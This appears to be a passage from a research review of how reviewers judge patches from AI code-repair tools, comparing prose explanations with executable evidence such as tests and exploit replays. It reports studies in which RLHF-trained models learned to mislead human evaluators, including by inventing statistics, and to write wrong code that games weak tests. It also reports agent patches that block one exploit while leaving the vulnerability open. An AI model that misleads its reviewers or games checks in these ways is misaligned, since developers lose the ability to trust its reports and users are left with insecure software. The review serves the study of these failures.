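Training could also lead a tool to write convincing explanations for wrong fixes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing, the reward model probably won't distinguish them either, and training will favour convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

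Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on models with about seven billion parameters, which are now of mainly historical interest. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their errors harder to catch:

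| Task and reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general-purpose reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students judged programs without any accompanying argument, so the programming result has little to do with explanations. The model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it learned to write wrong programs that also passed the few tests the students wrote for themselves. These programs were harder to read because they were more convoluted and had fewer helper functions. This is evidence that training against weak tests produces plausible but wrong code, similar to overfitting patches. The trained model wrote persuasive prose in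 the story task, where it invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative.

Later work has weakened the story result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the training code and found that it cut the stories very short. In about 86–88% of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the question, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model was never given the story, so the reward gave no incentive to answer correctly either.

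Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had raised rewards without improving accuracy. When they put the two problems back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result may have depended partly on the older model or on other details of the setup.

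Chandna and colleagues reran only the story task with the general-purpose reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts, but they didn't retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they think the published effects are probably much too large.

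A narrower claim still holds, which is that the danger is greatest when whoever gives the reward cannot check the answer. Developers of a repair tool can score its patches by running tests, but they have no such tests for its rationales. Raters who score rationales by how they read, without tracing the code, are in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the story.

### Accepting code because it looks right

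Evidence from working developers is more recent but less direct. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, who used AI coding assistants. Almost all (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and only 25.0% said they read every line thoroughly before running it.

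Respondents who more often accepted code because it "looks right" also reported more of these subtle bugs (a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 means that the two answers put respondents in the same order and 0 means no relation). Careful readers were less likely to accept code because it looked right (−0.68) and less likely to relax their inspection when the assistant presented an answer confidently (−0.62).

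These are correlations between answers the same people gave about themselves in a single survey, and Latif and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from them. Accepting code because of how it looks may well let bugs through. But someone who uses an assistant all day has more chances both to accept code this way and to let bugs through, and someone who has just found an embarrassing bug may remember being careless. The questions also covered AI-written code in general, so a respondent could have accepted code because of how it looked without reading any explanation of it.

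In the survey, about half of the respondents with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. Eladawy and colleagues found that experience didn't help people spot bad patches, but their participants were students, so few of them may have had eight years of experience.

Having another model review the fix doesn't remove the problem, because accompanying evidence also sways model reviewers. Liu and Gao (2026) found this in *Trusting the Tool* when they gave models false assurances about vulnerable code.

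### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best reply to the persuasion view accepts most of these findings but disputes the reason for them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Its example is an AI that claims a maze has a route to the exit. If the AI shows the route, a person can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall. Otherwise, the person must solve the maze or trust the AI.

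Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. The remaining three showed the same gain, but so did showing people only the AI's answer and confidence. Written rationales appear in both groups, so explaining an answer in prose neither ensures nor prevents the gain. The split is suspiciously clean, though. Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, and deciding what counts as allowing verification takes some judgment.

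Now suppose the maze has three exits and the AI claims to have found the nearest one. Seeing the route to that exit no longer proves the claim, because another exit may be closer. Many claims about patches are hard to check for the same reason. A rationale can include an input that crashes the old code, and the reviewer can run that input on the patched version, but one successful run doesn't show that the patch is right for every other input.

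Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the effect of making an AI's answers easier to check in five maze experiments with 731 participants. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer without checking. In the first experiment, participants had to pick the true exit from four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

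On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong advice. On the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, it reduced this overreliance. Those mazes take a lot of work to solve, so following the route saved far more effort than it did on the small ones. Further experiments found less overreliance when correct answers earned more money and when the explanation was easier to check. The harder one to check was a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", that participants had to trace onto the maze.

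This is good evidence against the idea that explanations always increase overreliance, and diagnosing an unfamiliar bug is surely more like the large maze than the small one. But an explanation can make checking easier and also make it seem less necessary. Suppose merging a wrong patch creates an hour of later work, and a careful check takes 20 minutes and always finds the fault. A reviewer who has no explanation and thinks the patch is 60% likely to be right expects an unchecked merge to create an average of 24 minutes of later work, so the check is worth doing.

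Now suppose that tool A's explanation cuts the check to 15 minutes. The patch is 63% likely to be right, so merging it unchecked would lose about 22 minutes on average, and the check is still worthwhile. But a reviewer who trusts the explanation as much as one from tool B believes the patch is 83% likely to be right, expects to lose only about 10 minutes by merging it unchecked, and skips the check even though the explanation has made it faster.

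Errors in the mazes were also unusually easy to recognise, because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. Some wrong rationales are as easy to recognise. If an explanation of the array patch claimed that no array holds more than three characters, a single longer array would refute it. ThinkRepair's explanation of Lang-12 had no such obvious error, because it described the diff accurately and was wrong only about the bug.

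## The view that executable evidence should come before prose

Supporters of executable evidence want reviewers to run a test before reading a patch's explanation. The Lang-12 bug, for example, appears when a caller passes an empty array of permitted characters, so a reviewer could have called the patched method with an empty array to see whether the patch handles that case.

The argument for this view is mainly about trust. When a tool supplies a test with its patch, the reviewer can run the test on the old and new code. The result is the same whether the test's author is a careful colleague, a language model or someone trying to slip in a bad change. With a sentence such as "this prevents the overflow", the reviewer has to trust the author or check the reasoning.

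A test result also doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the patch. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, language-model systems that edit files and run commands on their own. About 25% of the agents' security patches closely resembled fixes developers had already published. An agent may have recalled such a patch from its training data, which would make any reasoning attached to it unfaithful, but developers can still test whether the patch removes the vulnerability.

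The reviewer still has to judge whether a test is relevant. A test that checks nothing passes on every patch, and developers make mistakes when they judge machine-written assertions (the lines of a test that specify the expected result).

### A test that fails first

The simplest executable evidence is a test that reproduces the bug. The reviewer, or a script, uses it in three steps:

1. Run the new test on the unpatched code. It should fail, and for the reason given in the bug report.
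2. Apply the patch and run the test again. It should now pass.
3. Run the project's other tests, which passed before the patch, and check that they still do.

In benchmark terminology, the new test is "fail-to-pass" and the others are "pass-to-pass". The first step, checking that the new test fails on the faulty code, is easy to skip, but a test that already passes there is no evidence that the patch repaired anything.

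Either of two tests would have shown that the patch adding the condition `index<3` to the array-copying function was wrong. A fail-to-pass test could copy three characters into an array of two, which overflows both before and after the patch. A pass-to-pass test could copy five characters between arrays of five, which works before the patch but stops after three characters once the patch is applied.

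Tests are weaker evidence when the same model writes the test and the patch, because one misunderstanding can make both wrong. A test based on ThinkRepair's diagnosis of the Jackson bug would require a buffer with one segment to return something other than that segment. It would fail on the original code and pass on a patch that made this change, even though the test and the patch would both be wrong.

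### Replaying the exploit

For a security fix, the evidence is often a proof of concept, an input or short program that triggers the vulnerability. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, replayed such exploits against patches for 112 historical bugs in 84 open-source projects. They checked each patch in four steps:

1. Rebuild the program with the patch.
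2. Run the exploit ten times, because some flaws don't show up on every run. Only a crash caused by the vulnerability counts as a failure, since a program that correctly rejects a malformed input may also stop with an error.
3. Run the project's existing tests.
4. Add the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, and run the suite again.

A reviewer of a newly discovered vulnerability can carry out only the first three steps, because the developers haven't written a fix yet. The replay then provides most of the evidence about security.

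A replay is also weaker evidence if the repair tool has already seen the exploit. Le and colleagues tested this on 62 bugs in Go programs, using Claude Sonnet 4.0, a model from 2025. When the model didn't see the exploit's source code, its patches stopped the exploit in 43 cases and passed the developers' tests in 26. When it did, its patches stopped the exploit in 59 cases, 16 more than before, but passed the developers' tests in 30, only four more. On 25 bugs in C and C++ programs, where most of the exploits were unreadable binary files, supplying the exploit made no difference to either number.

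### Comparing values while the program runs

A passing test shows that the outcome has changed but not what happened inside the program. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It’s Correct*, built a tool called iFix that displays the values a program computes, side by side for the faulty code and several candidate patches. It works in four steps:

1. iFix runs the failing test and records the chain of method calls that leads to the faulty line.
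2. In each of those methods, it finds the variable set by that line, then every variable computed from it, and so on until it finds no more.
3. It adds logging code and runs the test on the faulty program and on each patched version.
4. It arranges the logged values in tables, with a row for each variable or expression and a column for each version, and colours the differences. If a loop produces many values, the table shows the first pass on which the versions differ.

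One of their examples is Math-30, an integer overflow in a statistical test that compares two samples. The program multiplies the two sample sizes and stores the product as a 32-bit integer, a type that can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. It then multiplies the product by the combined sample size plus one. With two samples of 1,500 values, this gives

1,500 × 1,500 × 3,001 = 6,752,250,000

This number is too large, so it wraps round to −1,837,684,592. The program divides it by 12 and takes the square root, which gives `NaN` (not a number) because the value is negative. The iFix table shows positive inputs producing a negative variance in the faulty version, which points to an overflow.

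For this bug, the repair tool CURE generated 33 patches that passed every test. The correct one stores the product as a floating-point number, which can hold much larger values. Another replaces the product with `n1*2*2`, which gives 6,000 instead of 2,250,000. Both patches remove the `NaN`. The table shows both values side by side, but to tell which is right, the reader has to know that this row should contain the product of the two sample sizes.

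Wang and colleagues tested iFix with 28 programmers, 20 of them students and 8 professional developers. Each participant worked on three of four Defects4J bugs, with a different kind of help for each bug and a limit of 20 minutes. They saw only patches that passed the tests and had to find the correct one.

| Help provided | Participants who chose a correct patch | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| iFix | 28 of 28 | 7.51 minutes |
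| InPaFer, which filters patches by asking the user questions | 26 of 28 | 11.13 minutes |
| A plain list of patches | 20 of 28 | 11.75 minutes |

Participants were significantly faster with iFix than in either other condition, and 27 of the 28 never opened the ordinary debugger while using it. This is good evidence that recorded values help people choose among patches. But every list contained a correct patch, so the experiment didn't test whether the tables help people reject a wrong patch when the list has no correct one, which is where Eladawy and colleagues' participants did badly. Some of the gain may also come from iFix grouping similar patches and showing at most five at first. No group received a written explanation, so the study doesn't compare recorded values with prose.

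The tool also works only on patches that change a single block of code. Many security fixes are bigger than that.

### Finding the inputs that a patch affects

iFix shows what happens on one failing test. A reviewer may also want to know which other inputs the patch affects. AvicennaPatch, which Eberlein and Raselimo (2025), in *Which Inputs Trigger my Patch?*, describe, tries to answer this by running the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and looking for cases where they behave differently. From these cases it forms a hypothesis about what the inputs have in common. It then generates more inputs to test the hypothesis and revises it if they don't fit.

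The result is a readable description based on the grammar of the program's input, which is the set of rules for what counts as well-formed. It can refer to an input's structure and to relationships between its parts.

For the `index<3` patch, such a description would read "the two versions differ on copies of more than three characters." From this, the reviewer would see that the patch affects ordinary copies between long arrays, which were not in the bug report. The description would be useful even without explaining why the patch uses 3, though the reviewer would still have to decide which version is correct on those inputs.

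The published evaluation covers 12 patches to seven programs. That is enough to show that the method can work, but not how often its descriptions would change a reviewer's decision.

### Turning a diagnosis into a test

Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AutoCodeSherpa*, go further and make the diagnosis itself executable. Their tool produces three conditions from a bug report. The input condition describes the inputs that trigger the bug, the infection condition what goes wrong inside the program, and the output condition the visible symptom. These roughly match the condition, cause and consequence that Liang and colleagues found in human explanations, but a computer can check them.

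The input and output conditions together form a property-based test. An ordinary test checks a few examples, while a property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a rule holds for all of them. For a function that computes reciprocals, the rule could be that any non-zero number multiplied by its reciprocal gives one.

Kang and colleagues' main example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had defined two functions, and evaluating `f(g(2))` should have given 16, but SymPy returned the expression unchanged. AutoCodeSherpa's input condition replaces the 2 with a range of integers, and its output condition is that the result is still an expression rather than a number. The infection condition, which the tool attaches to particular lines of the faulty method, is that the argument of a function is itself a function. This causes the bug because the faulty line doesn't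 evaluate the inner function first.

The tool checks these conditions against the unpatched program. If a generated input passes, or fails for an unrelated reason, the language model revises the test. The tool also checks that the infection condition holds on inputs that trigger the bug and doesn't hold on unrelated tests.

AutoCodeSherpa produced a property-based test for 433 of the 500 bug reports and feature requests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The input and output conditions were both correct in 318 of those tests (73.4%), and at least one was wrong in the other 115.

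Kang and colleagues then used the tests to screen 396 patches from another repair agent. They counted a patch as correct only if it passed the benchmark's tests and was equivalent to the developers' fix.

| | Passed AutoCodeSherpa's test | Failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 132 | 19 | 151 |
| Wrong patches | 140 | 105 | 245 |
| All patches | 272 | 124 | 396 |

Screening raised the share of correct patches from 38% (151 of 396) to about 49% (132 of 272), so a reviewer who accepted every patch that passed would still be wrong about half the time.

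87% of the correct patches passed and 57% of the wrong ones did. By Bayes' rule, passing therefore multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 1.5, compared with 1.1 for convincing text from the imaginary tool A and 3.2 for tool B. Failing is more informative, because only 15% of the patches that failed were correct, so the test is better at identifying patches to reject than patches to merge.

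AutoCodeSherpa still rejected more of the wrong patches than the two agents that Kang and colleagues compared it with. It rejected 105, while the tests those agents wrote rejected 29 and 47.

The researchers also looked at why 140 wrong patches passed. In just over a third of cases, the test checked only that an error no longer occurred, so any patch that suppressed the error would pass. In another 51 cases, the bug report described the faulty behaviour but not what should happen, as with the Jackson report. In most of the rest, the patch fixed the reported problem but the developers' own fix went beyond it. Calling those patches wrong is harsh, and counting them as correct would raise the share of correct patches among those that passed to about 62%, though it would also raise the starting share to just under half.

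### When stopping a crash counts as a repair

The main objection to executable evidence is that it covers only what someone runs. In security work, a tool can therefore block one exploit but leave the vulnerability in place.

Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates programs into instructions for a virtual machine. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into one array, which the virtual machine then reads. For one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

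The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. An agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the first argument was an array. This stopped the supplied exploit, but the same mistake still caused a bad memory read in a similar operation on arrays. If the first argument was an array, the check passed and the virtual machine treated that array as the whole list of arguments. The program then kept running with the wrong data instead of crashing.

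To find out how often this happens, Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, which contains 213 repair tasks in C and C++. In each task, the fix belongs outside the functions that were running when the program crashed. They checked patches against several crashing inputs found by automated search. They also ran harmless inputs and unit tests, and compared the results with those of a program with a manually checked fix.

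The top three agents passed more than 97% of tasks when their patches were tested only by replaying the original exploit. Their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82% when several exploits were used, and to about 50% when ordinary behaviour was also checked. Across 11 agents, relying on the single replay inflated the success rate by an average factor of 1.83. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which patching the crash site would miss the cause, so the gap is probably smaller for a typical vulnerability.

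Le and colleagues found the same problem in a broader mix of bugs. One of their examples is PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])`, with an empty array as one endpoint, crashed because the code mistook this mix of types for a pair of strings. The developers corrected the type check. An alternative patch, which raises an error unless both values are strings, also stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But it breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, a legal call in which PHP converts the string to a number. The developers had added a test for this call.

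They ran all 112 bugs with three generations of Anthropic's Claude models:

| Model | Stopped the exploit | Passed existing tests | Passed developers' tests | Exploit-stopping patches that failed developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Scoring only the replay would overstate how close the problem is to being solved. Opus 4.7 scored 90.2% on the replay, but about one in three of its successful-looking patches failed the developers' tests. The existing tests did little to separate good patches from bad ones because almost every patch passed them.

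Some of these failures may be unfair to the model. The developers' tests can check details that the bug report doesn't specify, and a patch that handles them differently may be just as safe. The PHP patch breaks a documented feature, so its failure is fair, but Le and colleagues' percentages don't separate fair failures from unfair ones.

The problem can also affect later models. Le and colleagues warn that training a model on patches that passed a replay may teach it to suppress the symptom. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests.

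Models are also improving on stricter measures. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports scores on a set of 63 vulnerabilities, counting only semantically correct patches. A 2025 version of Claude Code scored about 52%, and the best setups in early 2026 scored about 71%. All of these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so current failure rates may well be lower.

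### The dispute over the FLAWED study

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The argument that followed was largely about what counts as a fix. The researchers chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities whose official fixes involved several files, functions or code paths. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair each one under three working arrangements and with nine different prompts, 20 times for each combination. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

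1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Complete fix that preserved the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Complete fix that wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability still present, new vulnerability added, or both | 53.9% |

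The security firm Trail of Bits replied in September with a very different number, finding that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the supplied exploit. It also found that some prompts had instructed the models to apply a wrong fix or barred them from testing, and that the study had used only the default reasoning settings. Wheeler summarises the reply in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation.

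Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. A patch counts as a success in the 86% figure and a failure in the 26.0% figure if it closes the route used by the exploit but leaves a neighbouring route open, or if it blocks the exploit by rejecting valid input as well. As Wheeler notes, Trail of Bits states in its own review that 86% is far too high as a measure of full repair.

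A fairer comparison would use the share of FLAWED patches that closed the original vulnerability, whatever else they did. 山下 (2026) reports in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, a Japanese news article on the revised paper, that 51.5% left it open, so 48.5% closed it. The gap is still more than 37 points. Some of it presumably comes from attack routes that the supplied exploit didn't use, but the two counts also cover different sets of patches, and the FLAWED grades contain errors.

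The wrong instructions account for less of the low score than they seem to. According to 1Password, the rate of complete fixes that preserved behaviour rose only to 31% when the models received carefully checked guidance, and fell to 15% when the information about the cause or fix was wrong. By the study's own grades, removing the misleading prompts would therefore add about five points at most. Allowing tests in every run or using higher reasoning settings might have made more difference.

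The grading is a bigger weakness. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the study averaged the grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a polemical blog post, notes that by the paper's own account the automated grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The post also cites a check of 783 patches for "Copy Fail", a vulnerability in the Linux kernel. Comparing them with the corrected official code showed that 248 contained a known error, but the graders caught only 24. Grading errors like these would make the models look better than they were, while others could do the opposite, so the 26.0% is a rough estimate for six difficult cases.

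Neither side was neutral. 1Password used the study to launch a research team, and the paper criticised two patches from a project that Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes as a partnership with OpenAI. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that Trail of Bits was the previous employer of everyone who wrote the FLAWED paper. Hussain, who also used to work there, criticises the paper's scholarship and recommends PatchBench as more rigorous work on similar questions. PatchBench and the study by Le and colleagues both graded patches by running code and found that far more patches stopped the exploit than repaired the program, so the case for stricter checks doesn't depend on FLAWED.

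A mistaken explanation can lead to a bad patch as well as make one easier to accept. In the same study, according to 山下's report, 24.7% of patches were complete and preserved behaviour when the prompt contained no suggested fix, but the share fell to 7.4% when it contained a plausible but wrong one. Some models followed the wrong suggestion even after their own commands had turned up evidence against it.

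When 1Password asked the AI companies for advice, Anthropic recommended verifying fixes by running code instead of inspecting it, with experts in the code as the final reviewers. But more than a third of the patches counted as complete fixes in the study blocked the route to a dangerous operation and left the operation in place. For a vulnerability in Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, the models often escaped certain characters in user input before passing it to an unsafe evaluator. Replaying the known attack would show that it had failed, but an expert would notice that the unsafe evaluator was still there and that other inputs might reach it.

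### What a test can't tell the reviewer

As with the Jackson bug, running the code doesn't show what it is supposed to do. In the PHP case, a reviewer who runs `range(9.9, '0')` on the alternative patch gets an error, but can't tell that the error is a bug without knowing that PHP allows this mix of types. One sentence citing the documentation would be enough to explain this.

Tests also reveal little about why a fault arose. Kang and colleagues describe a case in which Microsoft's Copilot agent proposed a fix to the .NET project. The lead developer wasn't satisfied with the patch alone and asked, "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" For the mruby patch, an accurate answer would have pointed to the compiler, where the developers made their fix.

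A change description can also state which cases a patch covers. If the mruby agent had written that its check covered only assignments to part of a string, the reviewer would have had a reason to try the similar operation on arrays. Such a description would be useful even if it weren't persuasive and didn't include a full diagnosis.

AutoCodeSherpa combines the two kinds of evidence. After it tests its conditions, a language model can turn them into a written report. The model could still make a mistake when it writes the report, but a reader can check the report's claims against the tested conditions. When Kang and colleagues gave these reports to another repair tool, the share of its patches that passed the developers' test for the bug rose by 60.7%.

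Prose is also a good place to state untested assumptions. The Math-30 patch that the researchers counted as correct stores the product of the two sample sizes as a floating-point number, but Java multiplies the two integers before it converts the result. This is harmless with samples of 1,500, but with two samples of 46,341 values each, the multiplication would overflow and the patch would fail. A reviewer who read that the patch works only if the product fits in 32 bits would know which test to run next.

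## Experiments on whether explanations improve reviewers' judgments

A direct test of explanations would show two groups of people the same patches, some of them wrong, give only one group the explanations, and compare how many patches each group judged correctly. Few studies have done all of this. The closest is a small study of AutoSD, a repair tool that, like AutoCodeSherpa, combines prose with results from running the program. Other experiments used a different task, left out wrong recommendations, or measured trust, agreement or comprehension instead of accuracy.

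### An explanation built from debugger runs

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced AutoSD in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, and published an expanded journal version (2025) two years later. The tool ran on the ChatGPT model of the time, so its repair rates belong to history. Its explanations are still of interest because AutoSD produces them before the patch and checks parts of them against the running program. It follows a method called scientific debugging, which Zeller recommended to human programmers in 2009. The programmer keeps a written log of guesses and tests, and AutoSD has a language model do the same:

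1. The model reads the faulty method, the failing test, the error message and any bug report, and writes a hypothesis about the cause.
2. It writes a prediction and an experiment to test it. The experiment is either a debugger command, which stops the program at a chosen line and prints a value, or a small edit to the code followed by a rerun of the failing test.
3. A real debugger or test run carries out the experiment and returns the result.
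4. The model compares the result with the prediction and marks the hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided.
5. The model either tries another hypothesis, up to a limit of three rounds, or declares the debugging finished. Then it writes the patch.

The log serves as the explanation. A reviewer sees a summary of each hypothesis, colored green if the result supported it and red if not, and can click on it to read the whole step.

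One patch in the study added a call to `lower()`, which converts text to lower case. The change could look arbitrary from the diff alone. The explanation included a debugger result showing that the program held a header spelled "Chunked", and the capital letter caused the bug. A reviewer who read this knew where to look and what value to look for.

With the debugger, it was also easier to predict whether a patch would pass the tests from whether AutoSD had declared its debugging finished. Patches were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass when it had than when it ran out of rounds. When Kang, Chen and colleagues had the model invent the debugger's output instead of running it, patches were 11 points less likely to pass if the model had declared itself finished.

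### Twenty people and twelve bugs

For the human study, Kang, Chen and colleagues recruited 14 students and 6 professional developers. They chose 12 Python bugs, six from real projects and six they made by altering short programs. AutoSD's patches for all 12 passed the test that had originally failed, but four were wrong. Each participant reviewed six patches, three with AutoSD's explanation, and either said whether each was correct or answered "unsure". Everyone could see the faulty code and the failing test.

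Participants were more accurate with explanations on five of the six real bugs and two of the six artificial ones. They were less accurate on one bug of each kind, and there was no difference on the other three. Reviews took about the same time with and without explanations.

Accuracy fell on the two bugs for different reasons. On the real bug, the explanation made participants more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information. On the artificial bug, the participants who answered incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny, as the persuasion view predicts. But explanations improved accuracy on both of the wrong patches for real bugs, which is the opposite of what that view predicts.

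One of those wrong patches shows how a bad explanation can help reviewers. AutoSD's first hypothesis was that the program appended items in the wrong order, but it set a breakpoint on a line that the test never reached, so the debugger returned nothing. The model then began generating hypotheses that the test was wrong, instead of trying another line, and finally produced a patch that had little to do with its explanation. Participants rated this explanation unhelpful, yet those who saw it judged the patch more accurately than those who didn't. The log included the failed steps, so readers could see that the patch had no support. An explanation generated after the patch could have omitted those steps.

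These results are based on very few answers. Twenty people each judged six patches, for a total of 120 judgments, or ten per bug. About five of those ten came from people who saw the explanation and five from people who didn't, so a single answer could change either group's accuracy on a bug by 20 percentage points. If three of five people were right without the explanation and four of five were right with it, accuracy on that bug would count as improved.

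The split also wasn't always even. Among readers of the lower-case patch, 75% found the explanation helpful, compared with 16% for the patch with the failed debugger steps. These figures appear to represent three people out of four and one out of six.

If explanations had no effect and accuracy on each of the six real bugs were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise on at least five of them about 11% of the time (7 chances in 64). Kang, Chen and colleagues report a significant overall effect on accuracy (p < 0.05) from a Mann–Whitney test, but this test assumes independent observations, and each participant gave six answers. There is even less evidence on wrong patches, because each participant saw only two, for a total of 40 judgments, about 20 of them with an explanation.

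The study also can't separate the effect of the prose from that of the debugger's output, because participants saw either both or neither. The gain may have come from the printed values alone, since iFix helped people without giving any rationale. More than 90% of the students said the execution results increased their trust in the explanations, and some used the values to work out how the bug happened.

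More than half of the 14 students were satisfied with AutoSD's explanations, but only one of the six professionals was. Half of the professionals still agreed that a repair tool should provide explanations. The professionals found AutoSD's too wordy and wanted them connected to the program's specification or "business logic", which neither a debugger nor a test can supply. Without that connection, they argued, they would have to check the explanations rigorously and would still gain little from them.

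### Comments that restate the code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, on assertions instead of patches. The assertions were postconditions, lines of code that check what must be true when a function finishes and raise an error if it isn't. Reviewers need to judge this kind of code when a repair tool supplies a test with its patch.

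One function in the experiment returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1]. The wrong assertion for this function keeps the duplicates from the first list, so it expects [1, 1] and raises an error on the correct answer. When participants saw a correct assertion for the function, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% noticed that the wrong one was wrong.

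The full experiment used 26 short Python functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, could assume that each function was correct and had to judge whether an assertion described its behaviour. After the researchers removed rushed answers, 719 judgments remained.

Participants correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, an odds ratio of 2.94. Because they accepted the other 51% of the incorrect assertions, their approval multiplied the odds that an assertion was right by only about 1.4. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Participants who caught an error spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who missed one spent 97.

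Some assertions came with a comment that described them in English. Kaufman and colleagues prepared four kinds of comment for each assertion, and a fifth version had none:

| Comment | How it relates to the assertion | Estimated time per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.3 seconds |
| Exact | Has the same meaning | 114.5 seconds |
| Over-specified | Adds a requirement | 109.6 seconds |
| Under-specified | Leaves out a requirement | 111.8 seconds |
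| Incorrect | Adds one requirement and leaves out another | 105.3 seconds |

Comments did not improve accuracy, although the researchers had preregistered the prediction that they would. Even exact comments produced no significant gain over no comments. Comments added between 11 and 20 seconds to each judgment, presumably because people had to read them and compare them with the code.

The harm came from under-specified comments. Participants had significantly lower odds of answering correctly with these than with exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). They were right 54.3% of the time with an under-specified comment and 62.7% with no comment, though Kaufman and colleagues call that difference anecdotal. Participants' confidence, however, rose from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with an under-specified one (p = 0.005).

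An odds ratio of 0.58 and an accuracy of 54.3% imply that people with exact comments were right about 67% of the time, four or five percentage points more often than people with no comment. Good comments may therefore help, but by too little for this experiment to detect. The harm from under-specified comments is also uncertain, because the researchers didn't correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons, and even a modest correction would make the p-value of 0.037 non-significant.

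A follow-up study suggests why incomplete comments did more damage than incorrect ones. Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on five functions each, and in 31 of the 50 cases they read the English first and then used the code to confirm it. They often compared the parts of an assertion one by one with the description. Someone who does this with an incorrect comment may find a contradiction. But if the comment lists only two of three requirements, the same person can find both in the code and stop looking. The follow-up used only exact comments, so it couldn't test this explanation.

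In the follow-up, the ten programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases. They were wrong in 7 of those 12, and these errors made up most of their 11 wrong answers.

### From assertions to patches

Like wrong assertions, wrong patches are probably hard to spot. An overfitting patch, like the wrong assertion about shared elements, looks reasonable and fails only on inputs that the reader has to think of. Students in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment also accepted most of the overfitting patches they saw. Patches may be harder to judge than assertions, since a reviewer can't assume that any of the surrounding code is right.

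The result on comments applies to some kinds of explanation better than others. The comments described what an assertion required, much as a change description describes what a patch does. An under-specified comment therefore resembles a change description that leaves out part of what the patch does. Reviewers may well find everything such a description mentions in the diff and miss the rest.

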